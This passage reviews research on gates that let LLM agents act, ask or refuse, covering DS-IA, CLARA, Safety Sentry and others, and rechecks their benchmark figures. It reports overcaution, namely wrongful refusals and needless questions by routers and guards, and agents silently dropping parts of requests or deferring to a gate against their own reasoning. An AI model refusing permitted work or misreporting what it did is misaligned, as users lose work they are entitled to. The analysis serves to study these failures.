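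Suppose the user asks only for the bedroom lamp. The snapshot lists the lamp as off, and the router decides that it can't be operated, a mistake GPT-4o made with a bedroom light in HomeBench. The system returns `error_input` and stops. The stage 2 code would have found the bedroom, the lamp and the function, but it never runs because there is no command to check. Repeating the request may not help. Jin and colleagues ran DS-IA with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same sentence in an unchanged home should lead to the same refusal.

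Stage 2 can therefore catch unexecutable instructions that the router wrongly passes, but it cannot recover executable ones that the router wrongly rejects. If the router misses a share *m*₁ of unexecutable instructions and stage 2 misses a share *m*₂ of those that reach it, the whole system misses *m*₁ × *m*₂. When both shares are 20%, stage 2 lowers the miss rate from 20% to 4%. If the router wrongly refuses a share *f*₁ of executable instructions and stage 2 wrongly refuses a share *f*₂ of the rest, the false refusal rate is *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂, which is never lower than *f*₁. When both shares are 5%, stage 2 raises the false refusal rate from 5% to 9.75%.

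These numbers may overstate the gain on wrong passes. When the same model routes and generates from the same snapshot, it may misjudge the same requests in stage 2 that it wrongly passed in stage 1. However, when Jin and colleagues removed stage 1 in an ablation test, stage 2 still refused 83.3% of impossible single-device requests, against 88.7% for the full system.

Forced grounding is the one kind of wrongly accepted instruction that the code cannot correct. An action on the wrong device passes every check if that device exists and offers the function, as happened with SAGE's command for the study's dehumidifier.

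The repair can also fail because of how a designer connects the two stages. *CURA* (2026) describes a system for computer-use agents in which a feasibility gate judges each task before a second model, the executor, carries it out. The gate passed seven infeasible tasks. In four of them, the executor's reasoning identified the task as infeasible, but the executor still followed the gate's verdict because its prompt contained an instruction not to second-guess the gate. DS-IA's printed generator prompt contains no such instruction, and the code that runs after the generator does not use the router's verdict.

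Wrong rejections are most likely to matter for requests with a single part, which make up most of the valid requests in HomeBench. In the three-part example, if the router wrongly marks the lamp invalid, the request still counts as mixed because of the front door, and stage 2 still receives the sentence about the lamp. The router would reject the whole request only if it marked both the lamp and the door invalid. If it had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each part that can be carried out, it would wrongly reject 10% of requests with one such part and 1% of those with two.

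This asymmetry is a reason for the router to reject only clear cases and leave doubtful ones to stage 2. That is hard to arrange in DS-IA because its prompt specifies a strict evaluation and its output is true or false with no measure of confidence, so a designer has no threshold to adjust. Code could instead check the rejections too, if the router had to name the missing room, device or function in a separate field. The code would look up the name and overturn the rejection if the thing exists. This would have overturned the rejection of the lamp request, but it would help less when the router misunderstands the user's words.

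### The Intent Engine: requests for computing services

People who run software on many machines have a similar problem. They often state their requirements as service-level objectives (SLOs), measurable targets such as keeping processor use below 65%, and placement software looks for a machine that meets them. *Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) presents a system that translates an operator's sentence into SLOs. The test cluster had four Raspberry Pi computers at the edge (close to the users) and two rented machines in the cloud.

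The system has to reject a request if it is:

- unsupported, such as one for the lowest carbon footprint, which the system does not measure;
- ambiguous, such as one to put a service "somewhere sensible";
- conflicting, such as one for the machine with both the highest and the lowest memory use;
- malformed, such as a broken fragment of a sentence.

Any SLO produced from such a request would steer the placement software towards something that the operator never asked for.

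In DS-IA, a model judges the request before the system generates anything. In the Intent Engine, a model first drafts the requirements in an intermediate form, and code then decides whether to reject the draft. The code reduces each clause to a capability, a relation and a value, so "Keep CPU utilization below 65%" becomes (CPU utilization, ≤, 65). It rejects the request if the capability is not on a fixed list, or if the value or unit is wrong. This check happens after the model generates the draft, but before the system produces any SLO or any service is placed.

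The code also looks for contradictions between clauses. DS-IA's three questions do not cover these, so DS-IA would pass a request to turn the same lamp on and off, because each action is feasible by itself. For each capability, the code keeps a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*. A clause that requires at least *v* sets *L* to max(*L*, *v*), and one that allows at most *v* sets *U* to min(*U*, *v*). If *L* exceeds *U*, no value can satisfy the request. For example, "below 40% and above 80%" gives *U* = 40 and *L* = 80, so the code rejects it.

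Rules like these catch only what the designers treated as contradictions. When one clause specifies the edge and another the cloud, the printed algorithm merges them into "both" and continues. Yet the test set labels 12 requests as conflicting because they specify the edge and the cloud at once. Islam and Calheiros report that the system rejected 46 of the 49 conflicting requests, so something other than this rule must have stopped most of those 12.

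The Intent Engine rejects a whole request if any clause is bad, whereas DS-IA carries out the parts it can. The difference makes sense because the clauses of a placement request usually describe one machine. If an operator asks for an edge machine with the lowest carbon footprint and the system drops the part about carbon, the operator gets a different machine than requested, with no sign that anything is wrong.

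Models without a code check often make this mistake. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) gave ten small models the same test set with four kinds of prompt, all of which told the models to return an empty list for invalid requests. Of the 7,800 answers to invalid requests, 3,351 contained SLOs. In the most common kind of wrong answer, the model returned a single SLO for the location, the readable part of the request, and silently dropped the rest. Another 363 answers to conflicting requests contained both conflicting requirements.

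How a model classifies a request also depends on the wording. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote the requests as a busy operator might, without changing their meaning, and tested four of the models on them. The share of invalid requests rejected fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Reordering the constraints or turning them into a hasty list tended to hide contradictions, and surrounding a broken fragment with polite sentences made the fragment look like a normal request.

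Code that compares bounds is not sensitive to phrasing in this way, but it can only check what the model has put in the draft. This is a particular risk in the Intent Engine because Islam and Calheiros instruct the drafting model to leave out unsupported parameters. If the model omits the carbon footprint, the code receives only a valid request for an edge machine. This caused no failures in their test, where the three invalid requests that the system accepted were all conflicting ones. DS-IA's second stage has the same weakness, because its code cannot detect that the generator has changed the room.

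### What plays the part of the environment state

The Intent Engine has two records that together resemble DS-IA's environment state, but only one of them can lead to a rejection. This is the fixed list of nine capabilities:

- the location of the service;
- processor, memory and storage capacity;
- processor, memory and storage use;
- bandwidth and port use.

The other record is a snapshot of the cluster, which a monitoring program takes every ten minutes. The system uses it to fill in values in the SLO. When an operator asks for the machine with the lowest memory use, the system takes the figure, such as 34.271%, from the snapshot.

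The Intent Engine would therefore accept a request for a machine with at least eight processor cores, even though no machine in the test cluster has more than four. "Processor capacity" is on the list, and eight is an acceptable value. Of the 521 requests that the test set labels valid, only 399 had a suitable machine in the snapshot. The other 122 (23%) are well-formed, but no machine could fulfil them at that moment. They would count as unexecutable under the definition used for smart homes. The Intent Engine passes them to the placement software, which finds no match.

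In this respect the Intent Engine resembles older voice assistants, which compared a request with a fixed list of functions. DS-IA's answer, by contrast, depends on a complete and current snapshot of the environment.

The difference also affects how much text the model has to read. Islam and Calheiros estimate that a prompt containing the full snapshot would grow from 3,242 tokens for six machines to 501,726 for 1,000. Their system retrieves only the eight most relevant pieces of the snapshot for each value it needs, which keeps the retrieved text to about 2,000 tokens. DS-IA can't safely do the same, because a device that is absent from the retrieved text may still be in the home. When Li and colleagues tried retrieval on HomeBench, it supplied no useful information about device status for 74.5% of single-device instructions. A router relying on that text could wrongly reject many requests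 that the home could carry out.

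## How does a gate choose between acting, asking and refusing?

"Turn on the lamp" can call for three responses. If a bedroom has one lamp on and one off, the agent should turn on the one that is off. If both are off, it should ask which one the user means. If there is no lamp, it should refuse and say so. A gate that can only pass or reject requests handles the case with two unlit lamps badly. If it passes the request, the generator picks a lamp arbitrarily. If it rejects the request, the agent wrongly tells the user that it can't turn on a working lamp.

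Jin and colleagues use the two-lamp cases to show when a smart-home agent should ask, but DS-IA's router has no label for asking. When both lamps are unlit, the request passes the router's checks on room, device and function, so the router would label it valid. Any question to the user would have to come from a later step.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Designers of office software worked on this choice in the 1990s. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that read incoming email and offered to schedule appointments. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability):

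> EU(option) = *p* × *u*(option, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(option, not wanted)

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth the reverse. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, because it leads to the right result but takes some of the user's time. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are *p* for acting, 1 − *p* for doing nothing and 0.8 for asking. The system should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, act when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, the system should ask only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question is worth less than 0.5, the system should never ask.

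The threshold for acting without asking should also rise with the damage an unwanted action would do, so an agent should need more certainty to unlock a door than to turn on a lamp.

This explains when to ask, but not when to refuse an impossible request. LookOut does nothing when the user probably doesn't want its help. But someone who asks for a lamp in a room without one does want help, and clarifying what they want won't make the request possible. A gate with three outcomes therefore has to assess both what the user means and whether the agent can do it.

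### CLARA: comparing sampled actions

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) makes these two judgements one after the other for household robots. It sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. It first has a language model propose an action 15 times for the same command, each time with a different random selection of worked examples and the objects in the scene listed in a different order. The proposed actions should vary little if the command is clear, and more if it is ambiguous or infeasible.

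The uncertainty *σ* is the average distance between the proposals:

> *σ* = (1/*K*) Σₖ [2 / (*H*(*H* − 1))] Σ_{*i*<*j*} ‖*g*(*y*ᵢᵏ) − *g*(*y*ⱼᵏ)‖

*H* is the number of samples (15), *K* is the number of slots to fill in the action, such as the object to pick up, and *y*ᵢᵏ is sample *i*'s entry for slot *k*. The function *g* is an embedding, which turns words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar meanings. The formula here follows the paper's worked example because the printed formula inverts the constant.

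In that example, a robot sees a red, a yellow and a blue block and is told to "pick a block". Three samples choose three different blocks, and the distances between them are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3. The average is about 2.2 (the paper gives 2.1). If all three had chosen the red block, *σ* would have been 0.

CLARA treats a command as clear if its *σ* is below a threshold. Park and colleagues set this threshold at the 80th percentile of *σ* for a set of commands known to be clear, so about one in five of those commands counts as uncertain by design.

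For an uncertain command, the system tells the model what the robot can do and asks whether it can carry out the task, yes or no. If the model answers yes, the system treats the command as ambiguous, so the model writes a question for the user and the process starts again with the user's answer. If the model answers no, the system treats the command as infeasible. Neither answer returns a command to the clear class, so a clear command that scores above the uncertainty threshold always leads to an unnecessary question or a wrong refusal.

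Park and colleagues tested CLARA on about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the commands, and four people checked them. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, CLARA classified 71.0% of the commands correctly. The next-best method, which prompted the same model to choose directly among the three classes, got 53.2%. With GPT-3.5, CLARA's accuracy fell to 55.6%, compared with 48.0% for the next-best method.

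The distance formula probably explains little of this advantage. Park and colleagues also measured how well it separates clear commands from the rest, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unclear command scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. CLARA's AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.867 for a standard measure based on the model's own word probabilities. The sampling method is useful mainly when a developer can't see those probabilities. The larger gain seems to come from asking about clarity and feasibility separately.

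A small classifier could do better with enough labelled data. BERT reached 71.6% after training on 500 of the commands and 92.6% after 1,000. But when Park and colleagues trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, its accuracy averaged 33.3%, no better than guessing among three classes.

CLARA's main weakness is that its samples can agree and still be wrong. If forced grounding leads all 15 proposals for the store-room request to name the dehumidifier in the study, *σ* is 0 and CLARA treats the command as clear without checking whether it is feasible. Jin and colleagues make a similar objection to using a model's self-consistency to detect ambiguity in a physical environment.

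The printed failures show other problems:

- "Cook something delicious for me" scored 1.22 against a threshold of 1.24, so the robot started on the bacon without asking.
- A cooking robot was told to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal. The model judged this feasible, which Park and colleagues attribute to the familiar word "cooking".
- In a simulated home, a robot that hadn't yet found the saltshaker asked the user where it was, although it could have kept opening cabinets.

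Unlike an intent router, CLARA also checks a command after generation, though still before execution. It needs all 15 proposed actions to measure the uncertainty, even when the command is clear.

### Risk scores and hard limits

A gate can also ask a model to rate the problems in an instruction before anything generates a plan. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, do this for a robot that moves around an apartment. A language model reads the instruction and a text summary of the map, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

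- **Ambiguity (*s*ₐ)** is high for "Go to the chair" when there are several chairs.
- **Missing entity (*s*ₕ)**, which the paper calls hallucination, is high for "Go to the piano" when there is no piano.
- **Conflict (*s*꜀)** is high when the things named exist but not in that combination, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom.

The total risk is a weighted sum:

> *R* = 0.30 *s*ₐ + 0.40 *s*ₕ + 0.30 *s*꜀

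Ordinary code then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If *s*ₕ is above 0.80 or *s*꜀ is above 0.85, refuse.
2. If *s*ₐ is above 0.40, ask.
3. If *R* is at most 0.30, act.
4. If *R* is at most 0.70, ask.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Rules 1 and 2 are hard limits on single scores, and the others are soft thresholds on the total. The hard limits are necessary because a weighted sum can stay low even when one score is high. Suppose a user sends the robot to a piano that does not exist, and the model gives a missing-entity score of 0.9 and zero for the other two. The total is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. Under the soft thresholds alone, the robot would ask for clarification, although clarification cannot make the instruction possible to carry out. The hard limit on *s*ₕ makes it refuse.

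With these default values, the hard limits produce all the gate's refusals. An instruction that passes rules 1 and 2 has scores of at most 0.40, 0.80 and 0.85, so its total is at most 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.255 = 0.695. This is below 0.70, so rule 5 never applies. Without the hard limits, even an instruction with the maximum scores for both missing entity and conflict would reach only 0.70, and the gate would ask a question.

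The table shows what the gate does when only one kind of risk is present and the other two scores are zero.

| Risk present | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Up to 0.40 | Above 0.40 | Never |
| Missing entity | Up to 0.75 | Above 0.75 and up to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| Conflict | Up to 0.85 | Never | Above 0.85 |

The gate therefore passes an instruction with a missing-entity score of 0.7, and a small change in the conflict score can move its decision straight from acting to refusing, without asking. The planner, which can look up objects on the map, may still ask about or refuse an instruction that the gate has passed. But the gate is less strict about missing objects than the large weight on the missing-entity score suggests.

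The rules always give the same result for the same scores, but the scores are a model's judgement. The method doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that an object is missing. A developer who changed the model might have to set the limits again.

Sobczak and colleagues tested the gated system on 206 instructions for one simulated apartment, using GPT-5.4-mini in every system that had a language model. The gated system correctly asked for clarification on 36 of the 41 ambiguous instructions (87.8%). A planner with the same model and map tools but no gate asked on 24 (58.5%), and a simpler planner with the object list in its prompt asked on 32 (78.0%). The gated system also refused more conflicting requests than either planner, but it produced fewer correct plans for valid instructions.

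Whether a conflict should lead to a refusal is debatable. Someone who asks for the refrigerator in the bedroom may well want the one in the kitchen. The benchmark treats refusal as the correct response, but a person would probably mention the kitchen and ask. For instructions that contradict themselves, the scoring rules in Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain require the agent to explain the contradiction and ask for clarification. For risky, irreversible actions, they accept either a refusal or a request for confirmation. The two benchmarks therefore reward somewhat different behaviour.

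### Judging harm and context

CLARA and Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding refuse what the robot cannot do. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) uses the same three outcomes (execute, ask or refuse) to decide what an agent should be allowed to do. Its guard, a small language model, reviews each action after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The guard bases its decision on the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences.

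Chen and colleagues trained the guard on steps labelled with 14 patterns. Four of them call for execution, such as only reading data or making a single limited change. Five call for a question:

- a required detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment;
- it is unclear whether the user has the authority;
- the action is irreversible and has a large effect;
- the target matches several things, such as two files with the same name;
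- the action relies on something nobody has checked, such as whether a problem is really solved before its ticket is closed.

The remaining five call for a refusal: leaking data, tampering with audit records, stealing credentials, harming a named person and disabling a service. None of the 14 patterns covers a target that does not exist. SAGE's command for the study's dehumidifier would probably look like a single limited change, the kind of action the guard should let through. Safety Sentry could therefore work alongside an intent router but not replace one.

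The guard has one adjustable threshold, *τ*. Let *p*_E, *p*_A and *p*_R be the probabilities that the model gives to execute, ask and refuse. If refuse has the highest probability, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

> *q* = *p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A)

and executes if *q* is at least *τ*, or asks if it is lower. Raising *τ* produces more questions without changing any refusals, so an operator can make the guard more cautious without retraining it. The value that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system.

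A drawback of keeping refusals separate is that the guard can let an action run when refusal is nearly as probable as execution. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for execute, 0.15 for ask and 0.40 for refuse. Refuse does not have the highest probability, and *q* is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so with *τ* at 0.68 the guard lets the action run. A designer could add a rule to ask whenever *p*_R exceeds a chosen threshold.

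Chen and colleagues report two error rates that should be measured for any gate with three outcomes. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that the guard should have executed but asked about, and the under-ask rate is the share that it should have asked about but executed. The table gives the results on 1,436 test steps, in percent.

| Model | Correct overall | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
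|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Safety Sentry before training) | 52.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest over-ask rate, but only because it rarely asks. It executed more than half of the actions it should have asked about first.

Safety Sentry leads partly because it was trained on labels made with the same 14 patterns, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service left out of the training, its accuracy was 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It asked unnecessary questions more often than Opus (16.5% against 11.5%) but missed fewer necessary ones (7.7% against 20.5%).

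The right decision can also depend on the user. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm a routine change that the guard would normally let through. Chen and colleagues tested the same actions with and without a note about the user's preferences, choosing cases in which the note changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry was right in 88.4% of cases without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 81% in a separate test of 100 cases with contradictory or outdated notes.

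### Over-asking as a cost

A gate could avoid most wrong actions by asking about everything, but then the user would have to do much of the work. Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) found in *SAGE* that giving their smart-home agent a tool for asking questions could make it over-cautious, so that it asked the user instead of looking up the answer elsewhere. They changed its prompt to discourage this. If a user said "Put on the game by the dresser", they wanted the agent to search its record of the user's preferences first and ask which team the user follows only if it found nothing.

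In CLARA's tests on a simulated block-moving task, unnecessary questions achieved little. The robot could ask one question per command. The table compares CLARA with Inner Monologue, an earlier method that learns when to ask from examples in its prompt. Both used InstructGPT, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Commands | Asked about | Success before asking | Success after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
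| CLARA | Clear | 27 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| CLARA | Ambiguous | 72 | 16.6 | 55.6 |
| Inner Monologue | Clear | 88 | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| Inner Monologue | Ambiguous | 88 | 22.2 | 48.1 |

Inner Monologue asked questions about 88% of the clear commands and gained less than four percentage points. Both methods gained more than 25 percentage points on ambiguous commands.

Too many questions can also make a system less safe. Chen and colleagues point to human factors research showing that people who see frequent confirmation requests start to approve them without reading. After twenty questions about lamps, for example, a user may approve a request to unlock the front door without reading it.

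Some benchmarks now penalize needless questions. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, flags questions that repeat earlier ones, questions whose answers are already in the task, and series of three or more questions that improve the result too little. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the answer shifts the model's beliefs towards what the user wants. This is a better test than uncertainty alone, because an agent may be very uncertain about a request for a lamp that doesn't exist, but asking "Which lamp?" would not help.

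Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person and the agent are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each agent can search for missing information, ask for it, or continue with work that does not depend on it. Each failed search makes another search less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

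Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the human can answer while the agent works. This supports having a gate ask early about the unclear part of a request while the agent carries out the rest. If a user asks the agent to turn on "the lamp" and lock the front door, it can lock the door while it waits to hear which lamp. As with mixed instructions, this is safe only if the parts do not depend on each other.

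They also prove that no rule based on each agent's situation alone always gives the best order for answering questions. In 864 simulated cases, their policy, which accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They assume that searches and human answers are always correct, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

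### DS-IA and SAGE on 50 tasks

Jin and colleagues tested whether DS-IA asks fewer unnecessary questions than SAGE. They used the 50 tasks that Rivkin and colleagues wrote for SAGE, set in a home with two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights. Rivkin and colleagues had switched off SAGE's tool for asking questions so that their tests could run automatically, and SAGE completed about 75% of the tasks with GPT-4. Jin and colleagues switched the tool on and ran both systems with GPT-4o-mini, so their results are not comparable with that figure.

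DS-IA completed 71.43% of clear tasks without asking the user unnecessarily, compared with 42.86% for SAGE. On ambiguous tasks, where success meant stopping to ask, both systems scored 75%. DS-IA therefore seems to ask fewer unnecessary questions than SAGE while still asking as often when a task is ambiguous.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks were clear, which Jin and colleagues do not report. The percentages narrow it down. The figures for clear tasks are 3/7 and 5/7, so the number of clear tasks must be a multiple of 7, and the number of ambiguous ones must be a multiple of 4. If each of the 50 tasks counted once, only two splits fit:

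| Split | Clear tasks solved, SAGE | Clear tasks solved, DS-IA | Ambiguous tasks handled, each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 clear, 8 ambiguous | 18 | 30 | 6 |
| 14 clear, 36 ambiguous | 6 | 10 | 27 |

The first split is more likely, because Rivkin and colleagues designed the tasks to run without anyone to answer questions. Under the first split, DS-IA solved 12 more clear tasks, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 49 percentage points for the improvement. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Under the second split, DS-IA solved only four more tasks, which could easily be chance.

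The 75% for ambiguous tasks is weaker evidence. If there were eight of these tasks, each one changes the rate by 12.5 points, and the 95% interval for six successes is about 41% to 93%. DS-IA could be noticeably better or worse than SAGE at asking when it needs to, and this test probably wouldn't show the difference.

One of the detailed results also casts some doubt on the comparison. On tasks that require working out which device the user means, SAGE scored 46.15% and DS-IA 69.44%. No single number of tasks up to 50 fits both scores, because 46.15% requires a multiple of 13 and 69.44% requires 36. Jin and colleagues may have scored the two systems on different tasks or run one of them more often.

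The results also depend on which tasks count as clear. In the original tests, two-thirds of GPT-4's consistent failures came from somewhat vague commands that the designers expected a model to resolve with common sense. Others might reasonably say the agent should have asked what those commands meant.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the router. Jin and colleagues credit the router with matching vague requests to the state of the home before generation, but its printed prompt has no instruction to choose a lamp by whether it is on or off. They did not run DS-IA without the router on these tasks, so the generator or other differences from SAGE could account for some of the gain.

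## How much hallucinated execution does routing prevent?

On HomeBench, DS-IA refuses 87.04% of impossible requests for a single device, compared with 14.07% for the same language model without DS-IA. But when Jin and colleagues removed the router in a smaller test, the rest of the system still refused 83.29%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from something other than the router, probably the code that checks each command after the model writes it.

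### DS-IA's results on HomeBench

Jin and colleagues compared DS-IA with SAGE and with few-shot prompting with four worked examples. All three ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of requests that each system answered exactly as required.

| Request | Few-shot prompting | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, impossible | 14.07 | 29.84 | 87.04 |
| Several devices, all impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.46 |
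| Several devices, mixed | 0.49 | 1.77 | 24.49 |

DS-IA leads in every row, although it carried out fewer of the possible single-device requests than few-shot prompting did (50.40% against 66.96%).

The router does not block mixed requests, so the rise from 0.49% to 24.49% on them must come mainly from stage 2. DS-IA's F1 on these requests was 77.42, compared with 33.23 for few-shot prompting. DS-IA got most of the individual parts right but often made at least one mistake in a long request.

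The 38.46% for wholly impossible requests is weak evidence. HomeBench's test set has 97 such requests, and no whole number out of 97 gives 38.46%. The number of requests scored must be a multiple of 13 to give that figure, so Jin and colleagues probably scored at most 91 and perhaps as few as 13. The figure for mixed requests doesn't fit the full 4,072 either. The scoring may also have lowered DS-IA's result. Its router returns a single `error_input` when every part of a request is impossible, while HomeBench's official scorer requires one for each part. If Jin and colleagues used that scorer, a correct early rejection of a three-part request would have counted as a failure.

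SAGE's overall success rate was probably about 29.5%, almost the same as few-shot prompting (29.98%). Jin and colleagues report 1.77%, which they attribute to SAGE searching until it finds a false match or runs out of context. But 1.77% is also SAGE's score on mixed requests, so the overall figure is probably a copying error. The 29.5% comes from weighting SAGE's score on each type of request by that type's share of the test set.

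SAGE still failed to refuse about 70% of the impossible single-device requests. In response to one of these, the store-room request, it set the study's dehumidifier to 0. Jin and colleagues give no other example of a SAGE failure on HomeBench, and they do not count how many of the other failures also changed a real device.

The few-shot results are not a fully controlled comparison. All 12 scores match the ones Li and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B with four examples, so Jin and colleagues probably reused them instead of running the model again. This is reasonable, but differences in the examples, scoring or choice of requests could then explain part of the gap.

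### How much the router adds

The ablation test is a better guide to the router's effect, because Jin and colleagues ran both versions themselves on the same 1,000 tasks.

| System | Impossible single-device requests refused | Requests that reached the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Without the router | 83.29% | 1,000 |
| Full DS-IA | 88.69% | 819 |

They describe the reduced version as DS-IA without stage 1, with instructions going straight to the code generator. This implies that it keeps the rest of stage 2, including the verifier, though they don't say so.

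The router raised the rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points. That is about 7% of the difference between few-shot prompting and the full system.

Jin and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 tasks were impossible single-device requests. The share in the full test set is 39%, so the smaller set would contain about 390 if it had the same mix. The two percentages support this assumption, because 389 is the only total between 300 and 500 that could produce both. If the total was 389, the system refused 324 requests without the router and 345 with it. The difference is 21 requests, or about 5 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 8 points. The improvement is probably real but small.

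The router also missed more impossible requests than it caught. It stopped 181 of the 1,000 tasks. Even if all 181 were impossible single-device requests, it caught only 47% of the 389 such requests and missed the other 208. Stage 2 then refused at least 164 requests that the router had passed.

Most of the router's rejections made no difference to the rejection rate. Stage 2 alone missed 65 impossible requests. If stage 2 behaves the same with and without the router, the router caught 21 of them. Almost all of the router's other 160 rejections were therefore of requests that stage 2 would have refused anyway or that the system should have carried out.

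The router may miss some requests because its printed prompt has no function list. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026), a study of a smart-home controller that runs locally, adapted HomeBench's test set and counted 4,063 impossible single-device requests where the device was missing and 2,523 (38% of the total) where the device existed but lacked the function. At the same proportions, about 149 of the 389 requests in the ablation would involve a missing function.

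That cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the router missed all 149, it must also have let through at least 59 of the roughly 240 requests for missing devices, and it could have checked those requests against its snapshot.

### Why a lookup can do most of the work

Stage 2 uses almost the same prompt as Li and colleagues, so the prompt's wording does not explain why the reduced system refused 83% while few-shot prompting refused 14%.

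The verifier is the most likely explanation. Under few-shot prompting, a command for a missing device counts as a missed refusal, but DS-IA's code turns it into `error_input`, the answer the benchmark requires. Althoubi found that similar lookups caught most invalid shell commands.

If the generator refused 14% of the requests by itself, as it did under few-shot prompting, the verifier would have to correct about four-fifths of the remaining answers to reach 83%. This is a rough inference, because Jin and colleagues do not report how many commands the verifier replaced.

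This fits an example from Masood and colleagues, who asked three sizes of Qwen2.5 to turn on the bedroom air conditioner in a home without one. The 7B version, the size DS-IA uses, wrote a command for the missing air conditioner, which a lookup would catch. The 1.5B and 3B versions instead changed the temperature on the living-room thermostat, and a lookup would let those commands through.

If the calculation is roughly right, most of the hallucinated execution in the few-shot results was the less harmful kind, which would normally return an error in a real home even without DS-IA. In that case, the 14.07% is weaker evidence of forced grounding than Jin and colleagues suggest.

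The ablation gives an upper limit for forced grounding. A command that acts on the wrong device must pass every lookup, so it would be among the errors left after stage 2. There were 65 such errors without the router (16.7%) and 44 with it (11.3%). Some of these may instead be malformed answers or reflect mistakes in the benchmark. Masood and colleagues dropped 1,310 of the 15,476 requests in their adapted test set because the reference answers were inconsistent.

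By this measure, the router is more useful than it appears from the 5.4 points. It removed about a third of the errors that the verifier could not catch, which are the ones most likely to change something in the home that the user never mentioned.

### TRUST-NAV: a gate against planners with the same model

Sobczak and colleagues built a benchmark called TRUST-NAV to test the risk gate described earlier. It contains 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated 96-square-metre apartment divided into eight areas. Of these, 95 are possible and 41 are ambiguous, so the robot should ask about them. It should refuse the other 70, of which 40 mention missing objects and 30 combine real things in a way that does not match the map, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom.

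The table gives the number of correct decisions made by the gated system and four others. The closest comparison is a planner with the same model and map tools but no gate. A simpler planner has only the object list. The other two systems use no language model. One goes to the nearest object of whatever type the instruction mentions, and the other does the same for each step of a longer instruction, using properties such as colour when it can.

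| System | Missing object (of 40) | Conflict (of 30) | Ambiguous (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate and planner | 33 | 29 | 36 |
| Planner with map tools | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| Planner with object list | 27 | 26 | 32 |
| Nearest-object rule | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Step-by-step rules | 31 | 4 | 0 |

When the requested object was missing from the map, the gate did no better than the nearest-object rule. Both refused 82.5% of instructions, while the planner with map tools refused 92.5%. The nearest-object rule fails when it finds no object type that matches the user's words, and the benchmark apparently counts that failure as a refusal, even though the rule doesn't judge whether an instruction is possible. A word search is enough to reject a request for a piano when the map has no pianos.

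Adding a gate to a planner lowered the number of refusals from 37 to 33, even though any request that passes the gate goes to the same kind of planner, which can still refuse it. The gate probably asked a question in some cases instead of refusing, though chance differences between runs could also explain some of the drop. Asking which piano the user means is unhelpful when there is no piano, but it is not hallucinated execution, because the robot has not gone anywhere. Sobczak and colleagues do not report how many of the gate's seven errors were questions and how many were plans.

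The gate leads 96.67% to 86.67% on conflicts, but that is a difference of only three of the 30 instructions and could easily be chance. On the 41 ambiguous instructions, it leads the planner with map tools by 12, which is unlikely to be chance, and the planner with the object list by four, which could be chance.

Across both kinds of instruction that the robot should refuse, the gate correctly refused 62 out of 70 and the planner with map tools correctly refused 63. So the gate did not increase correct refusals. Its advantage over that planner was in asking about ambiguous instructions.

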